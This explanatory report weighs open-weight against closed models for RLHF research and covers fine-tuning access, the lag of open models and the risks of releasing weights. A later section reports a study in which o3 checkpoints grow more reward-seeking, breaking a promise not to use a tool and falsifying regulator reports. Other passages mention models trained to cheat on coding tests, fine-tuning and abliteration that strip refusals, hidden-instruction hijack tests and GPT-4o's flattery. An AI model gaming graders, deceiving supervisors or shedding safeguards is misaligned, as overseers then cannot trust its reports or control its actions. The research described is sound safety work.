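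The closed-model papers are more informative. The first 129 the team found all relied on prompting, and none fine-tuned GPT-4 or Claude 3. Because OpenAI offered fine-tuning, the team searched specifically for papers that had used it and found eight, all on versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The papers date from 2019 to 2024, and none of the open-weight models in the sample came with its pretraining data. The sample therefore lacks studies like those on Olmo's training stages, and the comparison probably understates what fully open models make possible.

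Post-training researchers increasingly use open models instead of closed ones, such as OpenAI's, to generate their data. Jiang and colleagues examined where papers got their training examples and reference answers. Closed models accounted for 32.2% of these sources in 2023, 19.9% in 2024 and 11.1% in 2025. The share from open-weight models rose from 12.2% to 25.0%, and existing benchmarks supplied most of the rest.

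The trend may rest on few papers. The four percentages for 2025 are exactly what 36 sources, four of them proprietary models, would give. The search ended in June 2025. The survey counted sources of data, so it doesn't show whether researchers were studying closed models less.

In other fields, the use of closed models seems to be growing. Michaelov and colleagues cite surveys, including one of clinical medicine, that found it common and in many cases increasing. The two trends are compatible because the researchers have different needs. Someone studying post-training has to change a model's weights and can now get good training data from open models. A doctor testing whether a chatbot can summarise patient notes only needs to prompt it, and may want to test the product that a hospital would buy.

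Researchers may also have used proprietary models more often even though the share of these models fell from 32.2% to 19.9%. In the searches by Jiang and colleagues, the number of papers on mathematics more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. If the number of data sources grew at the same rate, researchers would have used proprietary models over a third more often.

### The case for studying closed models

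The best reason to study closed models is that so many people use them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the flattery episode. Research on how chatbots affect people's decisions or moods should use the chatbots that people talk to, including their hidden prompts and filters. Results from an open model would be easier to repeat, but they would describe a different chatbot. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for this kind of research and for research on harm. If a product used by millions encourages someone to stop taking their medication, that matters even if no one can explain why it happened.

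The strongest models are also closed, and some abilities appear in them first. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) reports how twelve AI researchers said limited access affected their work. Seven mentioned abilities found only in larger models. One gave the example of telling a model that x and y stand for certain words and then continuing the conversation with x and y. GPT-4 had little trouble with this, but open models of the time did it so poorly that there seemed little point in studying how they did it.

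Open models have improved greatly since 2023, but the argument still applies to any ability that only the leading models have at a given time. It is most persuasive for safety research. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, researchers who wait for an open model to have it will start work after the public has been exposed to it.

Michaelov and colleagues reply that reported performance is usually a bad reason to choose a closed model, since the comparisons behind it are unreliable. This objection is fair when two models differ by a few points on a benchmark, but much weaker when a closed model does something no open model has done. In their own table, they allow closed models for demonstrating that a task is possible and for producing solutions that people can check. The validity of a mathematical proof, for example, does not depend on which version of a model wrote it or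 what its system prompt contained.

Changes between versions of a model are not always a serious problem. An opinion poll describes voters in a particular week, which nobody can go back to, so pollsters date each poll and repeat it. Researchers can do the same with chatbots, and a series of dated measurements would show how a product changed over time. A single measurement is not reliable evidence of a permanent fact about the model.

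Not having a model's probabilities can also matter less than expected. Miller and colleagues describe a method that estimates a model's confidence by asking the model how confident it is and comparing its repeated answers. The method did not perform significantly worse than methods with full access to the model's internals, though its developers said that access to the model's raw output scores would have helped.

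Closed models also require no hardware or technical skill, which opens research to people who could not run a large model themselves. This advantage has shrunk because several companies now run open-weight models for customers at low prices, and a publicly funded American service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, gives researchers free access to the internals of widely used open models. A doctoral student also told Bucknall and Trager that prompting a closed model enough times to get statistically significant results could become expensive.

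Closed models are useful in RLHF research for finding out how finished products behave, but they are poorly suited to finding out why. Some of the most useful studies therefore test both closed and open models. Miller and colleagues describe one in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on a handful of harmful examples weakened their refusals of harmful requests, as did fine-tuning on about 50,000 harmless examples. Testing the closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, showed that the problem affected a commercial product, and anyone can download the open one, Llama 2, to look for the cause.

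### What fine-tuning interfaces offer

The GPT-3.5 part of that study relied on OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, through which customers upload examples and OpenAI trains a private copy of the model. By June 2025 the interface offered eight models and a choice of SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning was available only for a version of the reasoning model o4. Customers could upload up to 512 megabytes of data and set the batch size, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. OpenAI returned the loss during training and the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly.

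OpenAI lets customers train GPT-4.1 with DPO. This is enough to test how a finished model responds to new data, but it has severe limits for research on RLHF. Customers can't see the weights, change the DPO loss or save the model's activations. They also start from a model that OpenAI has already post-trained in ways it does not fully describe. A researcher can therefore learn what additional preference training does to GPT-4.1 without learning the effect of the original training.

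Even this limited access is ending. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and in July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new training from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

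### Structured access for outside researchers

Under structured access, a company keeps control of a model's weights but gives outside researchers more access than ordinary customers get, usually through a special interface. Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers on AI safety to find out what such an interface would need. Of the 19 papers on making models behave as users want, 11 used models built by the researchers' own organisations and the other eight used open models. None used a company's interface, probably because nearly three quarters of these papers involved fine-tuning. Papers that evaluated models used company interfaces much more often.

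In their interviews, seven researchers, all at universities, said that access often determined which projects they took on. One wanted to know how RLHF changes behaviours it does not directly train. Without the training data, that researcher couldn't tell whether a worrying behaviour had come directly from the examples or had developed from something else the model learned.

The table compares the main features that Bucknall and Trager recommended with what was publicly available in 2026.

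| Recommended feature | Position in 2026 | Why it matters for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the model and its training | Companies disclose little | Researchers need to know whether a model had RLHF at all |
| Probabilities of possible outputs | Some interfaces, usually only for tokens the model produced | They reveal changes that ordinary replies hide |
| Stable versions | OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most models, but as little as two weeks for previews | Others need the same model to repeat a result |
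| Fine-tuning with details of the method | OpenAI is ending its self-serve service | Researchers can test how new preferences change a model |
| Related models, such as versions before and after fine-tuning | OpenAI scheduled two older base models for shutdown in September | They help to show which stage caused a change |

A company could meet several of these needs without releasing any weights. It could host the SFT and RLHF checkpoints of one model, switch off the system prompt and filters, and return the probability of any text a researcher submitted. Outsiders could then test whether the RLHF stage made the model more agreeable. To test whether particular preferences were responsible, they would also need the company to let them inspect the data and to run new training for them.

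Companies have reasons to refuse access. Miller and colleagues point out that the more a company reveals about a model, the more a competitor could learn about how to copy it. Bucknall and Trager therefore proposed limiting the most sensitive access to trusted researchers with relevant projects. This would better protect the company's secrets, but if the company decides who qualifies, it can turn away the people most likely to criticise it.

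Researchers would also remain dependent on the company after it gave them access. While Miller and colleagues were preparing their study, OpenAI changed its fine-tuning interface twice, and one change halved how much data customers could upload. A student who planned a three-year project in 2025 around fine-tuning GPT-4.1 would lose their fine-tuned models in January 2027 and be unable to train new ones. With an open-weight model, the student could keep a copy and finish the project whatever the developer decided.

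## Where open models fall short, and the risks of releasing them

The studies of released training stages used models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The leading closed models are more capable and were trained differently, so a finding about Olmo or Llama may not hold for them. Open models closer to the frontier would be better substitutes, but they would cost more to produce and could do more harm once released.

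### How far behind open models are

Analysts usually express the gap between open and closed models in time. They take an open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks and find when a closed model first scored as high, as *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does. By this measure GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached the same score in March. A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model of the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

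The research group Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index is too imprecise to rank models with close scores. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the company Moonshot, runs from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.

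The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about level with GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. CAISI (2026) had previously put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested hacking skills on 70 short tasks and found a smaller gap than in 2025, when it measured 6 to 10 months. Epoch's later estimates of the lag in particular skills, listed in *Open-weight models*, are longer than its general average.

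| Date | Source | What the tests covered | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | General ability | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability | About 6 months |
| Mid-2026 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Following furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
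| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The choice of tests explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on public ones and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. On GPQA, a public science test, it scored 91.4% to GPT-5.5's 95.5%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7% to GPT-5.5's 78.0%. Difficulty probably matters too, because GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, a hard but public hacking test. Lambert warns in Interconnects that an average can hide a dramatically different result on one test.

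All of these figures are for open-weight models. Nobody seems to publish a regular estimate for fully open models, which probably lag further behind. The nearest figure is for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which comes with much of its training data but may not meet the full standard used here. It scored 48 on the index where GLM-5.2 scored 51, according to OpenRouter's *The Open Weight Models that Matter* (2026). The models that researchers have used to study preference training are older and smaller. For example, Goodfire's 2026 work on harmful answers used OLMo 2, which dates from November 2024.

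### How their training differs

For RLHF research, differences in training may matter more than the lag. The largest difference is probably the amount of reinforcement learning. In a talk at Cornell University, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert showed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing power. Post-training's share rises from 5% in early 2024 to a forecast 55% in late 2026, while pretraining's falls from 67% to a forecast 7%. Post-training took about a sixth of the time that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) spent on its first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model. The two measures aren't equivalent, since one covers everything a company runs and the other covers a single model. But a policy that goes through much more reinforcement learning has many more chances to learn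 behavior that its reward wrongly favors, so some faults of closed models may hardly appear in open ones.

The order of training has changed as well. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train a separate specialist for each subject, then train one final model on its own responses, with the specialists as its teachers. He lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those trained this way. AMD did the same on a small scale for Instella-MoE, with two teachers. If developers apply preference training to one specialist, there may be no versions of the final model from before and after RLHF for researchers to compare.

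The preference data also differs, because leading companies still pay for private human feedback, whereas Olmo 3's preference pairs rely on model size and an AI judge. Other companies' models also wrote most of Olmo 3's SFT responses. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes an early dispute about such imitation. Some researchers credited it with drastic improvements, while others thought it improved only the appearance of the answers. Imitation also complicates the study of training stages, as it did with flattery in Tülu 3. Because Olmo learned from DeepSeek R1's responses, a habit that R1 got from reinforcement learning could first appear in Olmo during SFT.

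### Where open and closed models gave the same results

Few studies run the same test on open and closed models, and those that do rarely compare training stages. Two studies mentioned earlier, one on weakening refusals through fine-tuning and the other on recognising AI-written text, found similar problems in both kinds of model. These results suggest that some broad weaknesses of post-training carry over from open models to closed ones, but they give little indication of how large an effect will be.

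In CAISI's safety tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused when CAISI had it develop exploits over many steps without stating a bad purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American closed models did. CAISI also tested whether instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents could hijack a model working as an assistant. No publicly available attack succeeded against GLM-5.2, but attacks that software kept refining succeeded sooner against it than against the closed models.

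These results don't show that the closed models' own training made them safer, because CAISI tested the versions that the public uses, which include separate classifiers that can block a dangerous request. CAISI also had versions of some closed models with those safeguards switched off, but used them only to measure capability. Repeating the safety tests on those versions would have shown how much of the difference came from the models themselves.

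### A finding that needed OpenAI's checkpoints

A model may behave honestly because its developers want honesty or because it expects a grader, meaning any automatic process that scores its output, to reward honesty. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. OpenAI collaborated on the work with Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

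The researchers fine-tuned a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbook pages about what different people and systems prefer. In one version, OpenAI's grader preferred Python code with list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list, and users preferred ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

gap = rate(grader prefers it, users don't) − rate(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

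where each rate is how often that copy's code contains comprehensions. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. Documents about the grader alone would not have been enough, because a model might infer that users share the grader's taste and write comprehensions to please them. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so there was no behaviour to imitate.

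Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, all without safety training. They tested three coding habits and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed much less, so the later model had not simply become more responsive to all documents.

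They then tried the method on honesty, in a test where a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool it needs to finish a task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The late checkpoint therefore usually broke its promise when the documents said that leadership wanted honesty and the grader wanted results. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

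This is good evidence that the model's behaviour came to depend more on the grader during that run. However, the evidence comes from one run of one model family, on mostly short programming tasks, and the rise was much less consistent on some of the coding tests. Fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The o3 that customers used also had safety training, which these checkpoints lacked.

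The researchers checked their method on two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On the comprehension test, cheating raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Both changes were in the same direction as the o3 result, but their sizes differed widely. Because Redwood rewarded cheating until the models learned it, the experiment doesn't show what an ordinary open training recipe would do.

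Researchers could already run part of an open version using the released stages of Olmo 3 and the longer run of Olmo 3.1 Think. They would need new documents that replace OpenAI with Ai2. Copying the full design would mean fine-tuning 36 models per checkpoint, or 144 in all, on about 20 million tokens each. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that fine-tuning might take a few hundred hours on one H100, and generating about 600,000 responses would take more compute.

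The result might be hard to interpret. Olmo 3 may not have had enough reinforcement learning for the effect to appear, and its SFT data already included safety examples and reasoning copied from models that may have the same habit. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training extensively, and they warn that finding nothing in a new model could just mean the setup was poor. A closer equivalent would be a long reinforcement learning run with public checkpoints throughout and safety training left until afterwards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their shorter account for OpenAI's alignment blog, urges developers to examine checkpoints during training. Outsiders can do that only if someone pays for such a run and releases the checkpoints.

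### The cost and supply of fully open models

Lambert argued at Cornell in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible due to resource requirements", as pretraining was at the start of 2023. One reason is that tasks have become longer. In a day of Microsoft's production training, a typical mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and a single turn, while a typical software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Long responses also use more memory, and tasks without checkable answers need other language models as graders. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models' reasoning adds about 20% to the computing needed for the use it monitors. Lambert thinks the problem is solvable, but only with a lot of money and commitment.

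The argument applies to the largest recipes. A DPO experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model remains affordable, so most research on preference data could continue. Research on the effects of heavy reinforcement learning on a model is at much greater risk.

Fully open models also come from very few organisations, and Ai2 is the most important. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in 2026. Lambert, described in AI Engineer's *Nathan Lambert* as Ai2's former post-training lead, now runs Trillium Labs. By mid-2026, there was reason to doubt that Ai2 would keep training large Olmo models from scratch.

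On 30 November, Ai2 began a week of four releases covering language models, research and web agents, and a model that handles images. *Introducing Olmicro* describes the first release, a set of five base models trained from scratch, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 also released their data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 processors, and training the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines.

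Ai2 still trains models from scratch, including the Olmicro family, but the largest Olmicro model has less than a tenth as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The Olmicro models are also base models, so anyone studying RLHF has to add the SFT and preference stages. They could be a good replacement for Pythia, which Hugging Face used in its summarisation work, because their context windows hold up to 64,000 tokens, compared with Pythia's 2,048.

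Ai2 found that a trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest model's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. That is encouraging for anyone limited to small models, but RLHF may be less predictable, since some of Hugging Face's PPO runs collapsed only at the smallest size.

### The case against releasing weights

Much of the safety training in current models uses SFT and RLHF to teach a model to refuse certain requests, and anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to thousands of public language models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Another method, abliteration, removes the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing. Goodfire used a similar direction to find harmful preference pairs, so the same kind of analysis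 can help repair a model or remove its safeguards. Users can also leave out any separate filter the developer supplies.

Releasing an open model is also permanent. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o, but it can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can't see what people do with downloaded copies or cut off someone who misuses one.

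Altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to Casper and colleagues. Language models are becoming more useful to attackers. In October 2026, Epoch reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could write working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Closed models are probably still better at such work, but a company can watch for misuse of a closed model and block it. The joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) by UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3, an open-weight model, significantly weaker than the latest closed models.

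Chan and colleagues argue that cheaper fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because it makes it easier to add dangerous skills to a model as well as to remove its refusals. One of their examples is LoRA, which lets a student practise RLHF on one consumer GPU. They accept that cheap fine-tuning also helps defenders, and that nobody knows how the balance between attackers and defenders will change as models improve.

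Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, but developers can make tampering harder by keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Casper and colleagues cite work in which this filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. It seems to work best for whole areas of technical knowledge, such as those relevant to biological weapons, and poorly for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. That makes sense, since an attacker has to teach the model any knowledge it lacks, but can change a tendency just by altering how the model responds to requests it already understands.

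### The case for release

Supporters of open models answer that making models safe is largely experimental work, and that many more people can do it outside the leading companies than inside. The studies of training stages described earlier are good examples of this work. Critics of release accept much of this argument. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier, and Chan and colleagues call fine-tuning of downloadable models crucial for academic work. Ai2 says outsiders have used its releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge.

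This argument is strongest for models well behind the frontier. Researchers can trace a bad behavior to the preference pairs that produced it in a 7-billion-parameter model that would be little use to a serious attacker. Models already released will also remain available. But the o3 study suggests that some important faults grow with heavy reinforcement learning. If so, the models outside researchers most need to examine will often be the most dangerous to release. Structured access would avoid some of that danger but leave the company in control.

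Another argument rests on the lag between closed and open models, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) puts at about six months. The essay, which is neutral on release, suggests that closed models would give society that long to notice a danger and prepare. Its author also expects governments to ban open weights quickly after the first serious harm, but concedes that AI could make biological attacks far deadlier before anyone attempts one and prompts a ban. Six months is also a short time for hospitals and small companies to secure their computers, and several of the estimates above are shorter.

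Open models can also help with defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a 2026 breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk, thinks this is overstated because criminals can change tactics within a week, which a hospital can't do.

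### Which parts of a release are dangerous

Nearly all of this dispute is about the weights of capable models. The other parts of an RLHF release carry smaller risks, and several are more useful than the weights for finding out why a model behaves as it does.

| Part | Main risk | Use in RLHF research |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | People can remove safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies | Examining and retraining the model |
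| Intermediate checkpoints | Some have no safety training | Finding the stage where a behaviour appeared |
| Preference data | Someone could swap the labels and train a model to prefer harmful answers | Finding and testing the cause of a behaviour |
| Training code | Makes reinforcement learning cheaper for everyone, including attackers | Repeating a run with one change |
| Reward model | People can write text to score well, or train a model towards low scores | Testing what the training rewarded |

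Releasing an earlier checkpoint adds little danger if the model's final weights are already public, because anyone could remove the safety training anyway. Releasing a checkpoint of a closed model would create the same problems as releasing its finished weights. Preference data and reward models for everyday conversation are of little use to an attacker who has no capable model to train. Training tasks that teach hacking would be riskier, and developers have good reason to treat them more like weights.

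Casper and colleagues argue that a science of managing these risks needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. Developers of the strongest open-weight models often release the weights, which are the riskiest part, but keep the preference data that RLHF researchers need. A company that considers its best model too dangerous to release could still publish the preference data, reward model and training code for an older or smaller one.
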